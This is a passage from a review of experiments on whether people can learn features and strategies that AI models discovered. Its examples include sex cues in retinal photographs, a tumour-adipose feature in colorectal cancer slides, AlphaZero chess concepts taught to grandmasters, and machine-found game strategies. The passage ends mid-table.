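Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. Everyone watched a short illustrated presentation, which explained, for example, that the ring around the disc is brighter in women. They then practised on 50 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's eye and one woman's. They tried to pick the man's eye and were shown the right answer after each pair. The lesson took about 15 minutes. Participants took a test of 100 pairs, without feedback, before and after the lesson.

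| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than chance before the lesson, and both gained about 14 points. Years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to chick sexing, where finding the rule was harder than applying it.

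Nearly everyone seems to have learned about the same amount, rather than a few people learning very well while many guessed. After the lesson, the standard deviation of people's scores was about 4 points in each group. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points on 100 pairs, even if everyone's true accuracy were 66%. Scores this similar are what one would expect if everyone were applying the same simple rules.

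It is less clear why people did so much better during practice than in the final test. The practice pairs may have been clearer examples, or feedback may have helped people adjust from one pair to the next. The final test came in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the skill lasted.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the presentation from that of the practice, because everyone received both. The measurements suggest that the practice may have added something. The three measures of branching and length largely overlap, so suppose they count as one difference of 0.30, and that the other two differences are independent of it. Together they amount to

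√(0.30² + 0.24² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.43

standard deviations. Someone who could measure them all perfectly would choose correctly in about 62% of pairs, but people scored 66%. They may have picked up other cues from the 50 practice pairs, although the estimates are rough enough that the gap could be chance.

### Did people learn all that the network had learned?

The recovered share, which divides people's margin above chance by the model's, depends heavily on the choice of model:

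| Network | AUC | Ophthalmologists' share | Novices' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delavari and colleagues, public photographs | 0.66 | 101% | 102% |
| Delavari and colleagues, Vancouver photographs | 0.73 | 70% | 71% |
| Poplin and colleagues | 0.97 | 34% | 34% |

These shares are rough because the AUCs come from different sets of photographs, and Delavari and colleagues don't report how their network did on the pairs that people judged. Poplin and colleagues also had about 540 times as many training images. Still, the difference between 66% and 97% is probably too large to come only from the choice of photographs. People seem not to have learned to use most of the information about sex in a retinal photograph, at least after a lesson this short.

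Delavari and colleagues note that people did about as well as the study's own network. They call this consistent with the idea that people had acquired "all the knowledge leveraged from the CNN" (the network). But equal scores don't show equal knowledge. If a person and a network each judge 66% of pairs correctly for unrelated reasons, they will agree on

0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 55%

of the pairs. If the person has learned the network's rule, they will agree on nearly all of them, including the ones they both get wrong. Delavari and colleagues report people's accuracy but not how often they agreed with the network.

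The measurements show that men's and women's eyes differ in five ways, but they don't show that the network uses those differences. The network may also use differences that nobody taught. Other studies had pointed to the macula, the central part of the retina, but Delavari and colleagues did not notice a pattern there in their pictures. The area that vessels cover in the macula did differ between the sexes in the first 100 photographs (p = 0.028), but the published results of the second test don't include this measurement.

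*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that correctly identified sex in 85% of photographs from an outside dataset when the centre of the macula was healthy, but in only 69% when it was diseased. The network may therefore rely partly on that region. It was also right about 77% of photographs that specialists had set aside as too poor to grade, so it may use faint variations in brightness that people can't see. If so, a better explanation of the network would not necessarily help a human learner.

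### A quiz on the angle between two veins

An earlier attempt to teach the same skill was much less successful. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, describe a network that predicted sex with 82.9% accuracy. To find which regions affected its predictions, they slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc often changed the score substantially.

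They also tested one of their hypotheses directly on the network. In most women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes, which might leave a mosaic pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it was probably not relying on the pattern. Unlike measuring eyes, which can only show whether men and women differ, this kind of test can rule out an explanation of the network's decisions.

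Dieck and colleagues looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently and correctly, and noticed that the angles between certain blood vessels differed between the sexes. Several of these angles were correlated, so they chose the one that people could judge most easily, between the upper and lower veins on the side of the disc nearest the nose. This angle tends to be wider in men.

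In an online tutorial, people practised on 50 photographs with feedback, then took a quiz on another 50 without it. The 210 people who finished averaged 54% on the quiz, slightly but significantly better than guessing, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The recovered share was 12%. The best scores, around 70%, aren't evidence of unusual talent, because if all 210 people had a true accuracy of 54%, at least one would probably score 70% on 50 photographs by luck.

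These people judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two, but that explains little of the gap between the two studies. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 54% on single photographs corresponds to only about 56% on pairs. The content of the lessons may matter more. Dieck and colleagues had evened out the colours in the photographs, which would have made the ring around the disc less useful. The angle could also be hard to read. In one photograph that people always got wrong, it was unclear whether a vein counted as the upper or the lower one.

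Dieck and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how confidently people and the network classified the photographs, so people probably hadn't learned the network's rule. The researchers concluded that the network also used features that remain unknown, or that people might not be able to imagine. The second possibility goes well beyond the evidence, since the quiz taught little more than one angle.

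### Hand X-rays and heat maps

In *Beyond Human Perception* (Yune, Lee and colleagues, 2018), the learners had to find the rule for themselves. The study's network identified a person's sex from a hand X-ray with 95.9% accuracy for people aged 5 to 70. Two radiologists, one with 15 years' experience and one still in training, each judged 50 X-rays that the network had classified correctly with complete confidence.

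They then studied other X-rays labelled with the person's sex, 70 for the senior radiologist and 120 for the junior one. Each came with a heat map and with related training images that had strongly activated the network. The radiologists compared notes and then judged the original 50 again:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologist | 58% | 58% |
| Junior radiologist | 46% | 42% |

Neither had found any consistent difference between men's and women's hands. The heat maps tended to mark particular places, such as the base of the second and third bones of the palm in women and the joint between the two forearm bones in men, but they didn't show the radiologists which features there differed between the sexes.

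The study had only two radiologists and 50 X-rays, but it was probably large enough to reveal a gain like the one with retinal images. Someone who gets 66% of pairs right should get about 61% right when judging images one at a time, which would have meant about 61 correct answers out of 100 for the two radiologists together on their second attempt. They gave 50, a result that had only about a 1 in 80 chance if they had learned that much.

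The difference may lie in measurements that people can't easily make by eye. Yune and colleagues mention an earlier method that used eight bone measurements to distinguish men's hands from women's with 91% accuracy, but it worked only for adults. The most prominent known difference is bone size, and half the people in the X-ray collection were 12 or younger, so a small hand could belong to a woman or to a growing boy. Biederman and Shiffrar's point that people judge lengths poorly may also apply.

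Delavari and colleagues had also started from heat maps, but they added altered photographs, checked their ideas with measurements, and told learners what to look for. Yune and colleagues left all of that to the two radiologists. Their result shows that heat maps and labels weren't enough, but people might still be able to learn the difference.

### Tumour cells beside fat

Pathologists have had more success learning a feature that a model found. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicted from microscope slides which patients with bowel cancer would die of the disease. Its AUC for five-year survival was about 0.70. Facts that doctors already record, such as cancer stage, explained only 18% of the variation in its scores.

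Wulczyn and Liu (2023) report in *Learning from deep learning* that common interpretability methods did not clearly explain the rest. They therefore cut the slides into small patches. A second network, trained to recognise similar everyday photographs, measured how alike the patches looked, and an algorithm sorted them into 200 clusters. The researchers then calculated the survival network's average risk score for each cluster.

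One cluster scored 2.76, and the next highest scored 0.97. The top cluster's patches showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, so the researchers called it the tumour-adipose feature. A computer's measurement of how much of a patient's tumour belonged to this cluster predicted survival almost as well as the whole network did. The measurement's AUC was 0.66 against the network's 0.70 in one group of patients, and 0.68 against 0.69 in another.

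Wulczyn and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the feature. Five people studied 50 example patches, practised on 50 more with feedback, and sorted 200 new ones, half of them from the cluster. The three non-pathologists scored 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%, and the two pathologists scored 87.0% and 90.5%. The average was 91%, which is 82% of the way from chance (50%) to a perfect score.

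Unlike the lessons on sex, this one taught a machine concept. An answer was correct if it matched the algorithm's cluster, whether or not a pathologist would have grouped the patches that way. The test is direct evidence that people can learn a category that a machine defined, but this category was easy. It stood out partly because it looked distinctive. The other 100 patches were a random sample from the remaining clusters, so many of them probably contained little or no fat. The five participants were also authors of the study.

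*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reported a harder test with two pathologists in Italy. The pathologists studied the published patches, discussed them, and practised on some of their hospital's old cases. They then examined all the tumour slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. For each patient, they recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, in several places or widespread.

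They had learned a machine's category, but this time the study tested whether their scores predicted survival. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients in whom the feature was widespread died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Smaller amounts made no clear difference. For deaths from the cancer itself, the ratio was 2.29, but there were only 36 such deaths, so the interval was wide (1.09 to 4.70).

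The two pathologists agreed on 72% of patients when choosing among four grades, and on 90% when deciding only whether the feature was widespread. After correction for chance agreement, the 90% becomes 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. L'Imperio and colleagues point out that this is at least as good as the agreement usually reported for some signs that pathologists have used for decades. However, the study included only two pathologists, and they had worked out together how to apply the scoring system.

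### A feature that people had also found

Pathologists had independently described a feature similar to the model's tumour-adipose feature: areas at the edge of a tumour where cancer cells touch fat directly, with no other tissue or inflammation between them. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked how far the two overlap. All 25 of the most typical patches in the model's cluster met the pathologists' definition, as did 67% of the 175 cluster patches they reviewed. None of 125 patches from outside the cluster did.

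The main difference is that the machine's category also includes tumour cells that are near fat without touching it. Reitsam and colleagues looked at 138 cancers without direct contact. Survival was not significantly worse in the 45 that had the machine's feature than in the rest. The pathologists' narrower definition may therefore capture the part of the feature that is linked to survival, although the comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect of nearness alone.

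A network trained only to predict survival led researchers to nearly the same sign that pathologists had found by experience, which is a good example of the convergence some researchers expect between human and machine concepts. This overlap also makes the teaching result less surprising, because people were learning something they could evidently discover for themselves. There may be other cases besides contact with fat. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports more machine-learned tissue features, which were associated with the spread of bowel cancer to the lymph nodes even after the researchers accounted for known risk factors.

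Learning a feature is only one step towards using it. As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker in routine practice that a deep learning model had discovered first.

### Rules, impressions and measurements

These studies gave learners quite different things to work with:

| Study | What learners received | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delavari and colleagues | Several rules, 50 practice pairs | 52% | 66% |
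| Dieck and colleagues | A rule about vein angles, 50 practice photographs | – | 54% |
| Yune and colleagues | Heat maps on 70 or 120 labelled X-rays | 52% | 50% |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | 50 example patches, 50 practice patches | – | 91% |

The scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a verbal rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning a feature. The people who sorted tumour patches mainly needed a visual impression of the cluster, which they could get from examples. Dieck and colleagues could state their rule in a sentence, but the rule hardly helped.

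Measurements are harder to teach. A computer can use the difference between 349 and 333 nodes, but nobody can count that many at a glance. Delavari and colleagues therefore told learners to look for more prominent vessels, a sign that is easier to see but less exact. If a model's advantage comes from adding up many small measurements, a person could know every one of them and still be unable to judge the total by eye. A ruler or a computer program might help that person more than further teaching.

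In each of these studies, people also had to choose what to teach or notice a pattern themselves. Dieck and colleagues picked an angle because it was easy to judge, and Wulczyn and colleagues focused on a cluster that was visually distinctive and high-risk, so their results can't show how easily people could learn a typical feature of those networks. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the researchers may have overlooked the useful feature.

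It is uncertain how much the network contributed to the retinal lessons. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* and Delavari and colleagues both describe a study by Yamashita and colleagues, who measured features that eye specialists already knew. A combination of these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.78, higher than that of Delavari and colleagues' network. The combination included vessel angles and the colour around the optic disc, so researchers could have found some of the lessons' content without a network. But the study compared about 40 measurements in only 111 photographs without correcting for the number of comparisons, so its AUC may be too high.

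### Later studies

More recent research has found new features that clinicians might be taught. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell sex from photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently. They haven't yet confirmed this with measurements or tried to teach it, and the earlier study suggests that many such ideas will fail when tested on new photographs.

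*Glyph* (2026) describes concepts extracted from a medical imaging model, including some that an automatic labelling method could not put into words. Radiologists who looked at the images recognised a meaning in many of these unlabelled concepts. One picked out patients with badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. A specialist may easily recognise a concept that the automatic method could not label. However, recognising a familiar sign does not show that clinicians can learn a new one.

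People might be able to learn by practising with a model's answers, without anyone first choosing a rule to teach them. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices practised diagnosing lung nodules while an AI system showed them where each nodule was and how likely it was to be cancer. When they later worked without help, they did better than novices who had practised without AI, even though the system had not shown them which features mattered.

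Those novices were learning a diagnosis that doctors can already make, so the result may not carry over to features that doctors don't already recognize, such as a patient's sex in a retinal image. The retinal and hand studies weren't a fair test of this approach either, because participants had at most 120 labelled images to learn from. Hegdé's novices needed nearly 1,200 mammograms on average to learn to find cancers that radiologists can already see.

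## Can experts learn a model's concepts in chess and other fields beyond images?

In the medical lessons, a person usually had to study a model's pictures and decide what was worth teaching. In a study of chess, an algorithm did most of the choosing. The concepts came from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human, and the students were four grandmasters. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first reported the results in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Most of the figures below come from the version they published in 2025.

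These lessons taught a machine concept, because an answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations of the game. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in one layer, which is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already found that many human chess concepts could be accurately estimated from the network's numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

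To find concepts that nobody had named, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. If AlphaZero had a reason for its choice, something should be more strongly present in the chosen line. They looked for the simplest direction that meets this condition:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, with v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ is the layer's numbers t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. Keeping the total size of the weights small pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on only a few numbers. (Weights of zero throughout would also satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin.)

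Suppose a layer had only three numbers:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, step 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rejected line, step 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chosen line, step 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rejected line, step 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A positive weight on the first number alone gives the chosen line the higher score at both steps. The other two numbers are higher for the rejected line at step 1 and for the chosen line at step 2, so neither would work alone. The real layers had up to 16,384 numbers, and the researchers used several rejected lines that branched off at different moves. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

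They searched two late layers, where AlphaZero's games varied in slightly more independent ways than grandmasters' games did (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so the choice of move in these positions probably depends on things AlphaZero learned late in training.

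### Two filters

Many of the directions found this way represent ideas that people already know, or apply to only one position. The first filter therefore kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. For each concept, the researchers looked for positions in which the concept's direction separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The other network, the student, was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest.

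This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper links that figure to the 20% rule for picking a student, so it is unclear how many candidates failed because a student could not learn them.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

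The experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because its filters left only concepts that had already proved easy to pass on to a network. The novelty filter also compares only games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

### The grandmasters' lesson

All four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same ones. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved four new puzzles per concept. The preprint gives the lengths of the three phases as two hours, one hour and two hours. The researchers never told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were.

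| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** | **22** |

(The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakened the king, so White could later give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

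Another puzzle for the same concept also begins with a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice, this time of a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles share. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

### How certain is the gain?

If every answer were independent of the others, the standard error of the 22-point gain would be

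√(0.25 × 0.75 / 52 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 51) ≈ 0.092

or about 9 points. The true gain could then plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 40 points. The real uncertainty may be larger, since all 103 answers came from only four people.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The two falls totaled at least two puzzles, so the eight rises must have totaled at least 13 to produce the overall gain of 11. Even if these changes were spread as evenly as possible, the standard error would be about 0.32, and the gain would be less than three standard errors above zero. This is still reasonable evidence that scores improved, but it's much weaker than a gain of seven standard errors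 would be.

Scores did not improve on five concepts, and the researchers suggest that the new puzzles may have been harder, that a concept a network can learn may not suit a person, or that the grandmaster may have overthought the position. But with only four puzzles per phase, luck alone could explain all five. Suppose all 13 concepts were equally learnable, and the chance of solving a puzzle rose from 25% to 47% for each. On average, scores would then rise on eight concepts, stay the same on three and fall on two, which is what happened. We therefore can't tell from these results which concepts the grandmasters learned, or whether some were harder to learn than others.

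### The concepts or AlphaZero's style?

All the grandmasters received lessons, so nobody knows how much they would have improved just from doing a second set of puzzles. The two sets also contained different puzzles. The researchers assigned puzzles to each set at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with so few puzzles one set could easily have been harder than the other.

The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen positions in which the natural move was wrong, a strong player might become more suspicious of natural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for surprising ideas routinely, so a reminder would affect them less than it would affect weaker players.

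Unlike the experiment on grandmasters, the experiment on networks had a control group. Some student networks trained on a concept's positions, and others trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The networks trained on the concept improved much more than the others on new positions for that concept. They also improved on random positions, so part of what they learned was general. Part of what the grandmasters learned may also have been general.

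Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have separated the two explanations by also testing each grandmaster on puzzles from another grandmaster's concepts. If scores had risen as much on those puzzles, the lesson would have taught a style of play rather than particular concepts.

### A strategy that spread from machines to people

Outside chess and images, few experiments have taught people something a model discovered and then tested them alone. Nobody seems to have done this with concepts taken from inside a language model, although Kim and colleagues proposed such tests in 2025. The largest of those few experiments used a simple game. For *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues recruited 1,155 people and included groups that never encountered a machine.

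Players made ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each link they followed added to or subtracted from their score. The obvious strategy is to take the largest reward available at each step, which earns at most 2,000 (ten links worth 200 each). A better strategy accepts three losses of 50 to reach links worth 400, and can earn 2,650. A program learned this strategy after about five minutes of training, but only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered it.

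The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three players in the first generation were machines. People in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the players' scores but not whether they were human. On each of four networks, they watched and copied that player's moves, then tried again by themselves. They then solved four new networks alone as the held-out test.

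People who could learn directly from machines scored about 405 points more than people at the same stage in the human-only populations (95% confidence interval 293 to 514). Three generations later, when everyone had learned from other people, the gap was still 229 points (72 to 407). The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines. In each generation after the first, between 30 and 50% of people mentioned accepting losses when they described their strategy in writing.

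This is stronger evidence than the chess study because it includes human-only populations for comparison. People in both kinds of population had the same practice and the same chance to copy a good player, so the difference came from what the machines had discovered. The test measured points in the game, not agreement with the machines, though people's moves also became more like the machines'.

However, Brinkmann and colleagues built the game around a known human weakness, the tendency to avoid immediate losses. In their pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help but could not learn strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves. They designed the final game to fall between these extremes. It shows that people can learn a strategy they would almost never have found on their own, but not how often models discover such strategies.

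The evidence for Go comes from records of play rather than experiments. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that people played significantly better after AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and other research that found subtler changes in opening moves. No one controlled what these players had studied, so some of the improvement may have come from memorising sequences of moves rather than learning new concepts.

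### When an explanation makes people worse

A grandmaster can study AlphaZero's moves and work out the idea behind them, but less skilled learners may need someone to state it. In another line of research, a program learns a strategy as a set of logical rules, which researchers then translate into words. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues did this with noughts and crosses in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020). They disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands so that people couldn't rely on experience.

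The program's rules used the idea of a pair, two marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that gives her two pairs and leaves her opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins with the other. To win in three moves, she should first make a single pair that forces her opponent to block and lets her make two pairs on her next move.

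Everyone practised on nine positions and saw the correct answers. Some people also received explanations of the program's rules in words and pictures. The final test used 15 positions from the first test, rotated and flipped. The correct answers were the best moves in the game, so they did not depend on the program.

Some explanations led to significantly better scores than practice alone, and others led to significantly worse ones. Ai and colleagues propose two conditions for an explanation to help. First, the learner must not have to search through too many possible rules. If a program has m templates for building a rule, p basic terms and at most j conditions per rule, the number of possible sets of n rules is

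mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

With four templates, three terms and two conditions, there are 108 possible single rules but about 1.26 million possible sets of three. Using the explanation must also take less mental effort than working out the answer from scratch. The researchers estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. The idea of a pair reduces this effort, because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply.

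A correct explanation can therefore leave people worse off than the examples alone, even if their scores still rise with practice.

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) applied the approach to merge sort, a sorting method that programmers already know. Merge sort combines neighbouring numbers into ordered pairs, then combines the pairs into longer ordered lists until one list remains. The lessons taught merging and sorting in different orders. According to a later summary in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, the explanations helped people rediscover the method.

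### Language models as teachers

Researchers wrote the templates for those explanations by hand. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* describes a 2025 attempt to have language models do this work. The language models explained a strategy that another program had learned for finding a single fault in an electrical circuit. The best first test splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, compared with about 0.54 bits for a split of one and seven. People earned points according to how much information their chosen test would provide compared with the best available test.

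Several language models translated the program's rules into English, and the researchers chose from the explanations that other models had rated highly. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 studied these explanations, 42 studied short ones written by experts and 40 had no explanation. All three groups practised with feedback, then answered questions about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list.

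The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those given the experts' explanations chose better tests for circuits than those who had studied alone (p = 0.046) and those given the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). Both groups given explanations had seen highlights on the circuits, so highlighting can't account for the difference between them. But the researchers tried several ways of dividing the participants after finding no overall effect, so one of these results could be a coincidence.

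The experts' explanations focused on the main rule for choosing a test, while the language models' explanations were longer and more elaborate. Language models acting as judges preferred the elaborate ones. They also rated new explanations of the island game and merge sort above the handwritten ones from the earlier experiments, although only the handwritten ones had been shown to help people learn.

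## When people fail to learn, is the concept or the teaching at fault?

The two radiologists who studied hand X-rays with heat maps got no better at telling men's hands from women's. Either people can't learn that distinction, or heat maps and about a hundred X-rays are a poor way to teach it.

A concept is learnable if some way of teaching it, with enough practice, works for some people. One success proves this, as long as the score is too high to be luck and people couldn't have reached it by an easier route than learning the concept. A failure shows only that those learners didn't learn the concept from that lesson with that much practice, so stopping after one poor result can be a mistake. When people were taught to tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph, a rule about one angle between veins barely helped them, but three years later a lesson with several rules worked much better.

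A failed lesson is still evidence that people can't learn the concept, and its strength depends on how good the teaching method is. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a concept is learnable, and her method works for half of all learnable concepts. If the lesson fails, the chance drops to 33%. If the method works for only one learnable concept in ten, the chance drops only to 47%. If three independent methods that each work for half of learnable concepts all failed, the chance would drop to 11%. In practice nobody knows these success rates, and methods that share a flaw tend to fail on the same concepts.

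### Three Chinese characters

In 2018, Mac Aodha and colleagues found a failure that they could trace to the teaching. They taught people the true labels of three handwritten Chinese characters, the words for grass, mound and stem. People can learn these, since readers of Chinese do. But learners taught by EXPLAIN, the researchers' algorithm for choosing images with clear heat maps, scored 46.35%, while people who saw random images without heat maps scored 47.05%. Guessing would give 33%. People who saw random images with heat maps scored 58.90%, so the heat maps didn't cause the failure.

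The researchers suspected that two things EXPLAIN had taken from a neural network were at fault, so they replaced both. One was the network's features, the measurements that determined which images counted as similar. The other was the automatic estimate of how hard each heat map was to read.

For the features, 51 crowdworkers looked at grids of 24 images and grouped them by appearance, without knowing which character was which. If a worker put images A and B in one group and C in another, the researchers counted this as a judgement that A looks more like B than like C. A program used 414,160 such judgements to place the images in a five-dimensional space, with similar-looking images close together. The researchers built a new hypothesis space from these positions. They also inspected all 717 heat maps by hand and rated 589 as good.

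Another 81 people took new lessons of the same length. These are the average scores before and after the changes:

| Algorithm | Network's features, automatic ratings | Crowdworkers' features, hand ratings |
|---|---|---|
| STRICT (no heat maps, so no ratings) | 51.91% | 53.06% |
| EXPLAIN | 46.35% | 65.44% |

EXPLAIN's score rose by 19 points, nearly six times the likely standard error. The characters had not changed, so the original failure must have come from the teaching.

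It is harder to say which repair caused the improvement, because Mac Aodha and colleagues made both at once. STRICT uses the features but not the heat maps, and it gained only about one point, which suggests that better features alone did little. But EXPLAIN also uses features to favour typical images, so it could have benefited more from them than STRICT did.

The hand ratings also gave the clarity of the heat maps much more weight. The blurriest possible map could raise the product that EXPLAIN minimises by at most 18% under the automatic ratings, whereas a bad map doubled it under the hand ratings. Luck may also have contributed, since everyone taught by the original version saw the same 20 images, including the odd fourth image that probably misled them.

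Other people later learned the same three characters with Wang's MaxGrad algorithm and scored 81.9%, well above 65%. Rescaled to account for guessing, the three scores are 0.20, 0.48 and 0.73. If the characters had been a machine concept that nobody had ever learned, researchers could easily have taken the first score as a sign that people couldn't learn it.

### Estimating what a learner sees

The crowdworkers' groupings show how people in general see the images, but not what a particular learner is paying attention to halfway through a lesson. In *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022) tried to estimate that from the learner's answers.

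Their method uses two neural networks. One turns each image into a list of 16 numbers, which are the same for every learner. The other reads the images a learner has seen so far, with her answers and the corrections, and estimates how much weight she currently gives to each number. The estimate for each category is

score for a category = (learner's current weights for it) · (the image's 16 numbers) + a constant

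The higher a category's score, the more likely the learner is to choose it. Both networks are trained together to predict people's answers, right or wrong. The 16 numbers should therefore represent what people use to tell the categories apart, even if something else would separate them better.

Suppose two of the numbers stand for an animal's colour and its body length. If a learner's weights are large for colour and close to zero for length, she is ignoring length. A teacher could then show this learner animals that differ only in length. If no learner's answers depend on length, the teacher might suspect that people can't see it or don't think to look at it.

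Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on 150 people for each of three tasks. The lessons taught the true labels of the five butterflies, three kinds of retinal scan, or three kinds of invented creature called Greebles, which differed in body length and colour. Everyone saw 30 random images with feedback, then 15 without. The median scores on those 15 were 11 for butterflies, 13 for scans and 9 for Greebles.

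The researchers then predicted the answers of learners whose data they had left out of the training. The table gives the average precision of the predictions for the final 15 images, where 1 is perfect:

| Basis for the prediction | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Greebles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers correctly | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Images only, with fixed weights for everyone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
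| Past answers and true labels, no images | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Past answers, true labels and images | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

A learner's past answers clearly helped predict their answers on butterflies and scans, but a version without access to the images did almost as well as the full method. Most of the success apparently came from using the image's category and how well the learner was doing on that category. When the researchers withheld the true label of the current image, the full method's score for scans fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The method can predict people's answers, but there is little evidence yet that it recovers what they see.

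It also assumes that the 16 numbers stay the same throughout the lesson and only the weights change. That is reasonable for a session of about 12 minutes, but not for perceptual learning, where people may come to see features they could not use at first. Kondapaneni and colleagues gave everyone random images, so they did not test whether a teacher who had these estimates would teach better.

### Too faint, too many or too much to remember

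Some concepts may be impossible for people to learn. The simplest reason would be that the difference is too small or faint to see, like the head sizes of the invented bugs, which people struggled to tell apart even with arrows.

Another possible reason is that a model combines a large number of weak cues. Suppose two categories differ on 100 independent measurements, each by 0.2 standard deviations. The measurements follow a bell curve, and a learner has to pick the positive item from a pair:

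| Measurements combined | Total difference | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.2 × √3 ≈ 0.35 | 60% |
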